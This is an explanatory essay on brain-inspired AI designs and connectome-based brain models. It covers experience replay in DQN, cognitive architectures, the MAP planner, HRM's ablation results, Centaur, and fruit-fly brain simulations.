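An agent can use prediction errors to improve its next choice, but it also needs a memory for its experiences and a way to decide what to do. Builders have borrowed designs for both from the human brain. Removing a borrowed component shows how much the agent depends on it, but not whether it works the way the brain does.

### A fast memory that trains a slow one

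In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he still remembered much of his childhood. Memories seem to need the hippocampus at first and later come to depend on other parts of the brain.

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems in 1995. The hippocampus stores each episode quickly and keeps it separate from similar ones. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and uses the same connections for many memories, so it picks up what they have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates stored episodes, and each reactivation changes the cortex a little. Eventually the cortex can support the memory without the hippocampus.

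They used an artificial network to show why the cortex would have to learn slowly. The network had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly and a salmon can swim. They then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to get other animals wrong, because the training altered connections that those animals also used. When they mixed the penguin in with the original examples, learning took much longer but barely disrupted what the network already knew. On this theory, the hippocampus lets an animal remember something after one experience, while the cortex learns it gradually, mixed with everything else.

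Experiments on rats support the idea of replay. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton found that hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used stimulation to interrupt the brief bursts of activity in which much of this replay occurs. These rats learned a maze more slowly than controls that received the same stimulation slightly later. But the cortex can sometimes learn quickly. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues reported that rats that already knew where to find several flavours of food could learn where to find new ones in a single trial, and within two days could recall the new locations without the hippocampus.

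The engineering counterpart is DQN's store of past experiences, a method known as experience replay. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described the agent in Nature in 2015. DQN learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score, and on 29 of them it reached more than three-quarters of a professional games tester's score. It learned by repeating these steps:

1. Choose an action for the current screen, usually the one with the highest estimated value but sometimes a random one.
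2. Store a record of the screen, the action, the resulting reward and the next screen. The store holds about a million recent records and drops the oldest.
3. Draw 32 records from the store at random.
4. For each record, calculate the error r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). Here Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s, and "max" picks the best action available in the next state. This is the temporal-difference error with values attached to actions.
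5. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce these errors.

Without the store, DQN would learn from each frame as it arrived. Successive frames look almost the same, so the network would keep adjusting to the current screen and lose what it had learned about other situations, much as McClelland's network did with the penguin. Its own choices would make this worse, because if it came to favour moving left, it would mostly see the left side of the screen and learn little about the right.

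Mnih and colleagues tested replay by removing it. They also removed a second component, the target network, which is an older copy of the network that supplies the Q(s′, a′) in step 4 so that the target does not shift with every adjustment. These were the best average scores after a shortened training run:

| Game | Replay and target network | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
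| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 4,102.8 | 2,867.7 | 1,453.0 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

Removing replay did more harm than removing the target network in every game except Seaquest, where the opposite was true. In Breakout, the agent learned almost nothing without replay.

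DQN depends on replay to learn the kind of skill that people can probably learn without a hippocampus. Over several days, Molaison got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he did not remember having done it before. Breakout is more like mirror drawing than like remembering a birthday, yet DQN could barely learn it without replay. The usual account of neuroscience inspiring AI also simplifies the history, because Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay in 1992, three years before the theory of complementary learning systems appeared in full.

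Engineers later found ways to improve replay and to replace it. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues replayed surprising records, those with large errors, more often, and this beat random replay on 41 of the 49 games. A year later Mnih's group dropped the store of records and ran many copies of an agent in parallel. The copies were in different parts of the game at any moment, so their combined experience was already mixed. In 2024 Matteo Gallici and colleagues showed that suitable normalisation inside the network, which keeps its signals within a steady range, could make learning stable without replay or a target network.

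Many current language-model agents have only the fast half of the system. They save notes to a file or database and look them up later, but the notes do not retrain the underlying model. *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence* (Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi, 2025) lists transformers' lack of a memory that persists across tasks among their main differences from human cognition. Saved notes give an agent a persistent memory, but looking them up does not extract what many episodes have in common, as the cortex does in McClelland's theory.

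### Control by rules

ACT-R, the cognitive architecture that John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has separate modules for vision, movement, goals and memory for facts. Each module places one item at a time in a buffer. A central system checks a set of if-then rules against the buffers, and about every 50 milliseconds one matching rule fires and changes the buffers' contents.

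ACT-R makes numerical predictions about human behavior. A fact's base-level activation is the logarithm of a sum, to which each past use adds 1 divided by the square root of the time in seconds since that use. A use 100 seconds ago adds 0.1, and a use 25 seconds ago adds 0.2. In the standard version, retrieval time is inversely proportional to this sum, so a fact used at both times takes a third as long to retrieve as one used only 100 seconds ago. Anderson's group also assigned the modules to brain regions and predicted how blood oxygen in each region would change during a task.

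Soar, developed by Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, focuses on what to do when its rules do not settle the next step. It treats this as an impasse and sets up a subgoal to resolve it. When it succeeds, it saves the solution as a new rule so that the same impasse does not recur. Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, points out that similar reflective loops now appear in language-model agents that criticise and revise their own output. But a programmer had to write Soar's initial knowledge as rules, whereas a language model acquires a great deal of knowledge in training.

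### Giving language models the jobs of the prefrontal cortex

Taylor Webb, Shanka Subhra Mondal and Ida Momennejad combined the two approaches in the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), which they described in *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs* (Nature Communications, 2025). An earlier version, *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023), explains the observation behind MAP, which was that GPT-4 had the necessary abilities but did not coordinate them. GPT-4 often planned routes through doors that did not exist, but when asked about one of these doors separately, it could correctly answer that the door was not there.

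MAP therefore splits planning among six modules. Each is a separate copy of GPT-4 with its own instructions and, on most tasks, two or three examples. An ordinary program passes text between them in a fixed order. The Task Decomposer takes the current state and the goal and returns a subgoal. The Actor proposes moves. The Monitor checks them against the rules and sends illegal ones back with an explanation. The Predictor predicts the state each legal move would produce, and the Evaluator estimates how many moves would then remain. The Orchestrator decides whether the agent has reached the subgoal or goal.

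Mondal and colleagues compare these modules to parts of the prefrontal cortex, the front of the brain's frontal lobes. They liken the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, which responds when possible actions conflict. The Predictor and Evaluator correspond to the orbitofrontal cortex, and the Task Decomposer and Orchestrator to the anterior prefrontal cortex.

Mondal and colleagues' main test was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. Psychologists have long used it to study planning, including in patients who plan badly. To keep GPT-4 from relying on solutions from its training data, they disguised the puzzle as three lists of numbers, A, B and C. Only the last number in a list can move, and it can only join a list whose numbers are all smaller. The goal is to get 0, 1 and 2 into list C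 in that order.

Suppose all three numbers start in list A. 0 has to reach C first, and 1 and 2 are in the way, so the Task Decomposer sets a subgoal with 0 in A and both 1 and 2 in B. If the Actor proposes moving 1 to B, the Monitor rejects the move because 1 is not at the end of its list. The Actor then proposes the two legal moves, 2 to C and 2 to B.

MAP looks two moves ahead. If 2 goes to C, the next move can put 1 in B, which leaves the agent one move from the subgoal. If 2 goes to B, putting 1 in C leaves it three moves away, and taking 2 straight on to C leaves it two away. An accurate Evaluator therefore favours moving 2 to C. Repeating the process gives this plan:

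| Move | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 2 | empty | empty |
| 2 to C | 0, 1 | empty | 2 |
| 1 to B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 to B (subgoal reached) | 0 | 1, 2 | empty |
| 0 to C | empty | 1, 2 | 0 |
| 2 to A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to C | 2 | empty | 0, 1 |
| 2 to C (goal reached) | empty | empty | 0, 1, 2 |

After the third move, the Orchestrator marks the subgoal as complete, and the program gives the other modules the final goal instead. MAP makes no real move until the whole plan is ready.

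The Evaluator has a weakness in this problem. It scores states with a formula that GPT-4 wrote, which adds up each number's distance from its target position, plus a penalty for each number in the wrong list. GPT-4 wrongly described the formula as never overestimating the distance. Applied exactly, the formula also gives the same best score to both opening moves, although one leaves MAP one move from the subgoal and the other leaves it three moves away. MAP breaks ties at random, so it could easily start with the wrong move. Mondal and colleagues examined a run in which MAP failed 6 of 24 problems and found that the Actor and the Evaluator had both made mistakes in all six, while the Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator had made none.

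The comparison systems included GPT-4 used in several ways, a "debate" among copies of GPT-4 with identical roles, and tree-of-thought, an existing method that also searches through possible steps. Mondal and colleagues then removed MAP's components one at a time:

| System | Three-disk problems solved (%) | Illegal moves (%) | Four-disk problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 11 | 30 | 2 |
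| GPT-4, two solved examples | 46 | 12 | 1 |
| GPT-4, examples with reasoning | 42 | 22 | 5 |
| Multi-agent debate | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| Tree-of-thought | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| MAP | 74 | 0 | 24 |
| MAP without Task Decomposer | 50 | 0 | not tested |
| MAP without tree search | 32 | 0 | not tested |
| MAP without Monitor | 27 | 31 | not tested |

The components matter, and the Monitor matters most. The Task Decomposer's instructions include a puzzle-solving strategy that psychologists sometimes teach to human volunteers, but this strategy does not account for most of MAP's lead. When Mondal and colleagues gave it to plain GPT-4, the model's best score rose only to 50 per cent.

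The evidence that MAP's modules correspond to brain regions is weaker than the evidence that they improve its score. A Monitor that checks moves against written rules would help any planner that breaks them, regardless of what the anterior cingulate does. Mondal and colleagues write that they needed the Monitor because language models tend to violate constraints, which is an engineering reason. Surprisingly, none of MAP's modules corresponds to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the upper side of the frontal lobe. *"Cool" and "Hot" Executive Functions*, a study of people with schizophrenia, reports that researchers mainly associate tower puzzles with this region.

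MAP's results on other tasks were mostly good. It found 95 per cent of four-step routes through a set of connected rooms, against about 50 per cent for the best alternative. On a disguised block-stacking task it solved 27.4 per cent of problems, against 10.6 per cent for the best alternative. When the rewards in the rooms changed, it did no better than GPT-4 with examples (48 and 54 per cent). Mondal and colleagues left out modules that a task did not need or that cost too much to run. MAP ran without its Task Decomposer on the room tasks and without tree search on the block-stacking task, so the Tower of Hanoi is the main test of the full design.

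The original version of MAP called GPT-4 about 149 times per Tower of Hanoi problem. Storing and reusing earlier answers cut this to 42 with no loss of accuracy. Modules compare less favourably with newer models. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that models trained to reason at length could solve the standard puzzle with three disks and more, without separate modules. This fits the pattern Sutton described, in which a hand-designed structure helps until general training catches up. MAP still has one practical advantage in that a user can see which module made a mistake.

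Many brain-based designs have never been tested with an ablation. *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) matches ten functions to brain areas, such as emotion to the amygdala and anterior cingulate, and suggests software for some of them. The paper reports no experiments, so nobody can tell whether an agent with this layout would do better than one without it.

### Learning which module to use

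In MAP, programmers decide when each module runs. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns this itself. The agent is a recurrent network, one that carries information from each step to the next, and it serves as a model of the prefrontal cortex. It can take ordinary actions, such as choosing a snack, or "mental actions", which request information from another module that stands in for regions such as the hippocampus. Each mental action slightly reduces its reward, so the network has to learn when further thought is worth the loss.

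In one task, the agent chose between two or three snacks. Attending to a snack returned a noisy estimate of its value, and switching to another snack carried an extra penalty. After training on reward alone, the agent spent more time on snacks it had examined less, and with three snacks it soon stopped considering the worst one. People's eye movements show both tendencies. Chen and colleagues could also decode the agent's estimate of each snack's value, and its certainty, almost perfectly from the network's activity.

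They then compared the agent with recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques choosing between two pictures. As the monkeys decided, the activity alternated between a pattern for one picture's value and a pattern for the other's. The agent's activity did the same. In both, the activity alternated more often before a wrong choice and when the rejected option was more valuable. The network had not been fitted to any neural data.

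But some of the resemblance follows from the design. The agent can attend to only one option at a time, and Chen and colleagues made it sample for a minimum period, so some alternation was almost guaranteed. The finer details are better evidence of a shared mechanism, but other systems that compare options one by one might produce them too. To show that the mechanism is the same, researchers would need to disturb both the monkey's cortex and the network during a decision and find the same change in their choices.

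The Brighter Side of News' *Brain-inspired AI model adapts and plans without massive data centers* describes another brain-inspired planner, GCML, which takes a promising step, reassesses its position and chooses again instead of calculating a long chain of actions. It generates its options with some randomness.

### When the brain-like part did little of the work

In the summer of 2025, a model with only 27 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) drew wide attention for doing well at puzzles that defeated much larger systems. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attributed the success of the model, usually called HRM, to a design inspired by the brain, where slower, higher areas of the cortex guide faster, lower ones.

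HRM has a fast module and a slow module, each with its own internal state. In each cycle, the fast module updates its state several times, using the puzzle and the slow module's current state, and then the slow module updates its state once, using the result. With two fast steps per cycle and two cycles, the order is fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. The model then produces an answer and decides whether to stop or repeat the whole process, up to 16 times. It learns when to stop through Q-learning, as DQN does, but without replay or a target network, and Wang and colleagues cite Gallici's work to justify leaving these out.

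The main test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 40.3 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with a mouse's brain. Their measure, the participation ratio, estimates how many dimensions a system's activity uses. It equals (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the amount of variation along one dimension. The ratio is 4 when activity varies equally along four dimensions and close to 1 when almost all the variation is along one. The trained slow module had a ratio of about 90 and the fast one about 30. The ratio also rises from lower to higher areas of the mouse cortex. The two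 modules of an untrained HRM had almost equal ratios, so the difference came from training. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence was correlational and did not show that the hierarchy was necessary.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested HRM and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM scored 32 per cent on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which the testers considered impressive for such a small model, and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When they replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

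Most of the performance came from other features. Letting the model refine its answer once during training raised its score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Refinement mattered mainly in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time still beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points. Training on the test puzzles' own examples also helped. HRM had trained on the example pairs from 960 puzzles, including the 400 in the test, though not on the test answers. When trained on only those 400, it still scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for all 960. Rotating, flipping and recolouring the puzzles to create extra training data also helped a great deal.

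Wang and colleagues had also compared HRM with a transformer, and HRM scored more than twice as high. But that transformer lacked both the two-speed design and the repeated refinement, so the comparison could not show which had helped. ARC Prize kept the refinement in its comparison and changed only the modules.

Later work suggests the same conclusion. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced the two modules with one two-layer network of 7 million parameters, which scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) treats the split between modules as irrelevant to its analysis and raises HRM's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5 to 96.9 per cent by other means.

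Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, interfered with the two modules to find out what each does. On Sudoku, the slow module holds the developing solution. Freezing its state after the first step cut accuracy by about 9 points, while freezing the fast module's state made almost no difference. On mazes, the fast module holds most of the unfinished route. Replacing its state with one from another maze cut the rate of valid paths by 43 to 56 per cent from the fourth step on, while replacing the slow module's state had little effect until the end. Training therefore gives the modules whatever roles suit the puzzle, and the slow module is not consistently a planner.

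HRM still has merit as engineering, even though the hierarchy, its new borrowing from the brain, contributed little. Wang and colleagues also listed recurrence, the repeated revision of an internal state, among the ideas they took from the brain, and the ablations support its use. But recurrence was already familiar in AI, and the 2018 Universal Transformer had combined it with a learned decision about when to stop.

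### Agents fitted to people's choices

Centaur is a model trained on human choices, with no brain-like components. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who described it in Nature in 2025, started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They collected 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. They wrote out each experiment in words and trained a small set of additional weights to predict what each participant would choose next.

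Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on participants whose data were not used in its training. On average, it gave their choices a probability equivalent to about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the original Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure, and its internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, although it was not trained on brain data.

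Critics object that predicting choices does not reveal the process that produced them. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could repeat back 256 digits in a memory test, when most people manage about seven. A model with a human-like working memory should fail where people fail. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices, each depending on the one before, and its behaviour drifted from that of real participants. The original tests had always given Centaur the person's earlier choices, which provide a good deal of information about the next one. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an instruction to give a fixed answer. Centaur often still chose what people had chosen under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the answers rather than on understanding the task.

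In their paper, Binz and colleagues defend Centaur as a tool for finding theories and a step towards a unified one. They showed how it can help find theories using an experiment in which people chose between two products based on expert ratings, some more reliable than others. Using a language model, they generated the hypothesis that people count the favourable ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. They turned this into a simple model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the simple model did not. In many of these, people had sided with the most reliable expert against the majority. After they revised the simple model to combine the two strategies, it predicted choices about as well as Centaur and remained simple enough for a person to understand.

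This is a good answer to the complaint that Centaur is useless to science, but the point about mechanisms still holds, because the explanation in the ratings experiment came from the simple model. Centaur only showed where that model could improve.

### Training on brain recordings

If choices contain too little information about the process behind them, brain recordings might supply more. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes adding brain recordings to the training of large general-purpose models. Donoso argues that everything people write or say comes from activity in their brains, so text preserves only part of that activity. A scan is also incomplete, but it may include thinking that text leaves out, such as how strongly someone considered a word before rejecting it.

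Brain data is scarce and expensive, so Donoso would use it only for the steps where it could help most. One of his two methods, reinforcement learning from human brain, adapts the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rating may reveal only part of how someone values an answer, and brain signals might reveal more. The other method, chain of thought from human brain, would use brain recordings to guide a model's step-by-step reasoning. Donoso has proposed these methods but has not yet trained a model with them.

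Donoso cites smaller studies as encouragement. In 2010 Iñaki Iturrate and colleagues trained a robot by using the electrical brain responses of people watching it as rewards. In 2018 Ruth Fong and colleagues used brain scans to decide how much weight an image classifier should give each training picture, and its accuracy improved.

A third study he cites has serious problems. In 2017 Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that a network could use electrical recordings from the scalp to identify which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. They also used what the network had learned to help classify images. But the volunteers had seen all the pictures of each kind in a single block. Ren Li and colleagues showed in 2020 that the network could succeed by detecting slow changes in the recording that had nothing to do with the pictures. When they showed the pictures in random order,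 accuracy fell to about chance.

The same risk applies, on a larger scale, to Donoso's proposal. Recordings contain information that text lacks, but much of it concerns blood flow, muscle movement, tiredness or the equipment. A model trained to match the recordings will use whatever improves the match, and researchers can't separate the useful signal from the rest without some idea of which mechanism it reflects.

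## Turning a wiring map into a running brain model

A wiring map shows which neurons can affect which others, so a modeller can build a model from those connections instead of training a network to imitate recordings of neural activity. Researchers have taken this approach furthest in the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*.

### From a dead fly to a table of connections

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes a map of one male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Seven electron microscopes ran for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue in three dimensions. The image consists of 160 trillion cubes, each 8 nanometres across. The cubes have to be this small because the thinnest nerve fibres are only tens of nanometres wide.

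Software then works out which cubes belong to which neuron. Januszewski and Jain (2026) explain in *A connectomics milestone* that their flood-filling network starts at a single pixel and finds all the others in the same object, much like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program. The map loses connections if the network breaks a neuron into pieces, and gains connections the fly never had if it merges two neurons.

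People correct these errors by hand. For the male fly, this took about 44 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. Berg's team checked every fragment with more than 100 synaptic connections and is confident it found essentially every traceable neuron.

Other software counts the synapses. It found 46 million sites where a neuron releases its chemical messenger and 312 million sites on the receiving side, since one release site in a fly usually faces several neurons. About four in five detections were correct, and the software found about four in five of the real synapses. Only 40.1 per cent of the connections, about 125 million, have a corrected neuron at both ends, mostly because many fine receiving branches are still loose fragments. Anyone who builds a model from these connections assumes that the losses are spread fairly evenly, so that a pair of neurons with twice as many counted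 synapses really has about twice as many.

The last thing to infer is whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets. This depends largely on its neurotransmitter, the chemical it uses to signal to other cells, which an electron microscope does not show directly. Image-recognition software predicts the neurotransmitter from the appearance of the synapses. In the female fly brain that Shiu's group used, the software assigned acetylcholine, which usually excites, to about 55 per cent of neurons. It assigned glutamate to 24 per cent and GABA to 14 per cent, both of which usually inhibit in flies. It assigned dopamine, serotonin or octopamine to the remaining 7 per cent, whose effects are harder to classify as excitatory or inhibitory.

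The result is a very large table. Each entry gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another, with a plus sign for excitation or a minus sign for inhibition.

### A model neuron with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned such a table into a running model of 127,400 neurons. They used the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, leaks charge over time and spikes when its voltage reaches a threshold. Two equations describe it:

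dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input that has recently arrived. In the first equation, the voltage moves towards V₀ + g with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. In the second, g fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, and its voltage returns to −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

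A spike reaches the next neuron after 1.8 milliseconds and changes that neuron's g by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two. If neuron A makes 40 synapses onto neuron B, each spike in A raises g in B by 11 millivolts if A is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if A is inhibitory.

Every neuron in the model has the same constants, and all but one come from earlier studies of flies. The exception, 0.275 millivolts per synapse, is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that driving the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second would make one feeding motor neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

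These numbers determine how much input a neuron needs to fire. Each spike raises g, and the voltage follows, but g fades before the slower voltage can catch up. Solving the two equations for a neuron at rest shows that the voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds after the spike, having risen by only (τ/T)^(T/(T − τ)) of the jump in g. With these time constants that is (1/4)^(4/3), or about 16 per cent. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so 26 synapses acting at once would not be enough, even though their combined jump in g would exceed 7 millivolts (7/0.275 = 25.5).

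One synapse therefore raises the voltage by about 0.043 millivolts, and a resting neuron needs about 162 simultaneous synaptic inputs, from one neuron or many, to fire. Repeated spikes add up, so the neuron needs fewer synapses if the input continues. If each synapse is active 100 times a second, about 51 are enough to bring the average voltage to the threshold.

The simulated brain is silent until the experimenter makes some neurons spike, usually sensory ones. Shiu's group ran each experiment 30 times, simulating one second each time. Simulating one second of sugar tasting took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

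### What the model got right

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart, to eat. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues drove the model's sugar neurons at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run. They then shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak connections, and MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 shuffled networks.

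The shuffled networks show that the response depends on the particular wiring. The true network's success is limited evidence for the model, because the free parameter had been set to make this same pathway work. Better evidence comes from neurons that played no part in the tuning. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight could activate MN9.

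The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. For each type, the model predicted whether stimulation at 50 spikes a second would activate MN9. The researchers then bred flies in which light switched on that type and watched whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

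The model correctly predicted the result for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types had any effect, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 92, or 87 per cent. It is more informative that the model found 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm, because 11 types picked at random would probably have included just one or two of the 14.

Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91 per cent were correct; excluding this screen, the figure is 84 per cent. These percentages do not measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces. The screen tested a yes-or-no question about one movement, in a simulated brain where nearly every other neuron was silent. Even the strongest sugar stimulus activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons. Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the simulation included no flying, socialising, learning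 or singing.

Some of the most convincing results were surprises. Researchers had thought that Ir94e taste neurons attracted flies to slightly salty food. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9 but, unlike bitter-sensing neurons, could not stop it from responding to strong sugar. Experiments on live flies confirmed both predictions.

The model also did well on a separate circuit that makes flies clean their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell in this circuit, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. Only the first group activated the cell in the model, and imaging in live flies showed the same, though both might be expected to activate it from the synapse counts alone. The model suggests that three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, but the researchers have not yet tested this in flies.

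### Why it made mistakes

Many of the model's errors arise because its neurons start each run silent. Real neurons often fire without any obvious stimulus, and inhibition works by reducing that activity, so it has no effect on a neuron that is already silent. For example, activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but has no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits Scapula, which inhibits Roundup, which excites MN9. In a fly, Phantom may work by silencing Scapula and so releasing Roundup from inhibition, but in the model Scapula is already silent.

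Another error seems to involve neuromodulation. The neuron type Usnea strongly affects feeding in flies, but the model predicted that it was neither necessary nor sufficient for feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like messenger that the model leaves out. In Usnea neurons alone, they blocked a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides, and the flies behaved as if those neurons had been silenced.

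The model can tolerate errors in the strength of synapses much better than errors in whether they excite or inhibit. Raising or lowering the strength of every synapse by 30 per cent reduced accuracy only from 91 per cent to 88 or 85. Treating glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory stopped bitter taste from suppressing feeding and raised the rate of false alarms in the screen from 1 to 16 per cent.

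### The same numbers in another fly

A harder test is whether the model works with a different fly's wiring without further adjustment. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied Shiu's constants to a map of a second female, with 172,433 cells in the brain and nerve cord. They chose 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour and wrote down the criteria for success before testing each one. A pathway passed if it produced the expected response and that response disappeared in a rewired network, where every neuron had different partners but kept the same number of connections and their signs.

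Seven pathways passed, including the response to sugar, its suppression by bitter taste, an escape response to looming objects and a command to groom with the front legs. Whether a signal got through depended mainly on the share of the target's input it supplied, and about 2 per cent was usually enough.

One failure revealed a gap in the map. In a real fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers an emergency jump by activating a motor neuron that drives the legs. The map shows only 13 chemical synapses between them, and in the model the signal did not get through. Real flies also have an electrical synapse there, which connects the two cells directly, but the map does not record it. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand to stand in for it, the motor neuron fired.

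They also tried giving every neuron a little random background activity, since real brains are never silent. This changed the effect of a neuron called DNa02, which steers a walking fly. In the silent network, DNa02 increased activity in the leg neurons on its own side. With background activity, it reduced that activity, as the animal's shorter steps on that side would suggest, though the reduction fell just short of the threshold set in advance. But the background activity also drowned out the response to sugar. Resting activity matters, but modellers can't restore it by adding the same noise to every neuron.

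The free parameter also transfers poorly between flies, as the sugar pathway shows. Shiu's group had chosen its value so that MN9 would fire strongly when the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second. With the same value in the model of the second fly, MN9 stayed silent at that input rate and fired only about twice a second when the rate was doubled to 200. This could be due to differences between the two flies or in how completely each map captured the synapses.

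The model's errors were larger for smell. In a living fly, an odour activates between 5 and 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, neurons that help the fly remember smells. In the model it activated 68 per cent, and they kept firing after the odour had gone. The main cause was one class of excitatory neurons early in the smell pathway. Weakening their synapses onto the next stage to 15 per cent of their original strength reduced the share of Kenyon cells responding to a typical odour to about 7 per cent. The software had also predicted the wrong neurotransmitter for APL, a large neuron that normally keeps Kenyon cells in check, so APL excited them in the model.

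### Filling the gaps by training

Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome does not give the current or delay of each synapse. One way to fill such gaps is to hold the wiring fixed and train the missing values so that the network does something the real circuit is known to do.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues turned a wiring map into a running model of the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. To avoid fitting every neuron and connection separately, they assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties, and that the strength of a single synapse depends only on which two types it connects. This left 734 unknown numbers to fit.

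They then showed the network film clips and trained it to estimate how fast and in which direction each part of the picture was moving. A second network converted the neurons' activity into this estimate. It received only the activity at that instant, and motion is a change over time, so the fly network had to compare the present image with earlier ones. The training adjusted the 734 numbers, plus those of the second network, to reduce the error, and used no recordings from real neurons.

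Lappalainen and colleagues compared the result with 26 published studies of real neurons. Some visual neurons respond more to light increasing and others to light decreasing. Taken together, the best trained networks predicted the right preference for all 32 neuron types where it was known. They also identified T4 and T5, the neurons where the fly first detects the direction of motion.

This required both the true wiring and training. Networks with the true wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted preferences for light or dark well but preferences for direction badly. Networks that were trained with only a rough map of which cell types connect to which predicted neural activity poorly.

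Training does not always find the fly's own solution. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same wiring on the same task and looked at T4c, a type of neuron that responds to upward motion in real flies. T4c also responded to upward motion in one group of networks, but it responded to downward motion in another and had no preference in a third. The group that matched the fly had the lowest average error, at 5.297, but the error of the group with the opposite preference was only slightly higher, at 5.316. Researchers who trained a single network and relied on its low error could easily have got the mechanism backwards.

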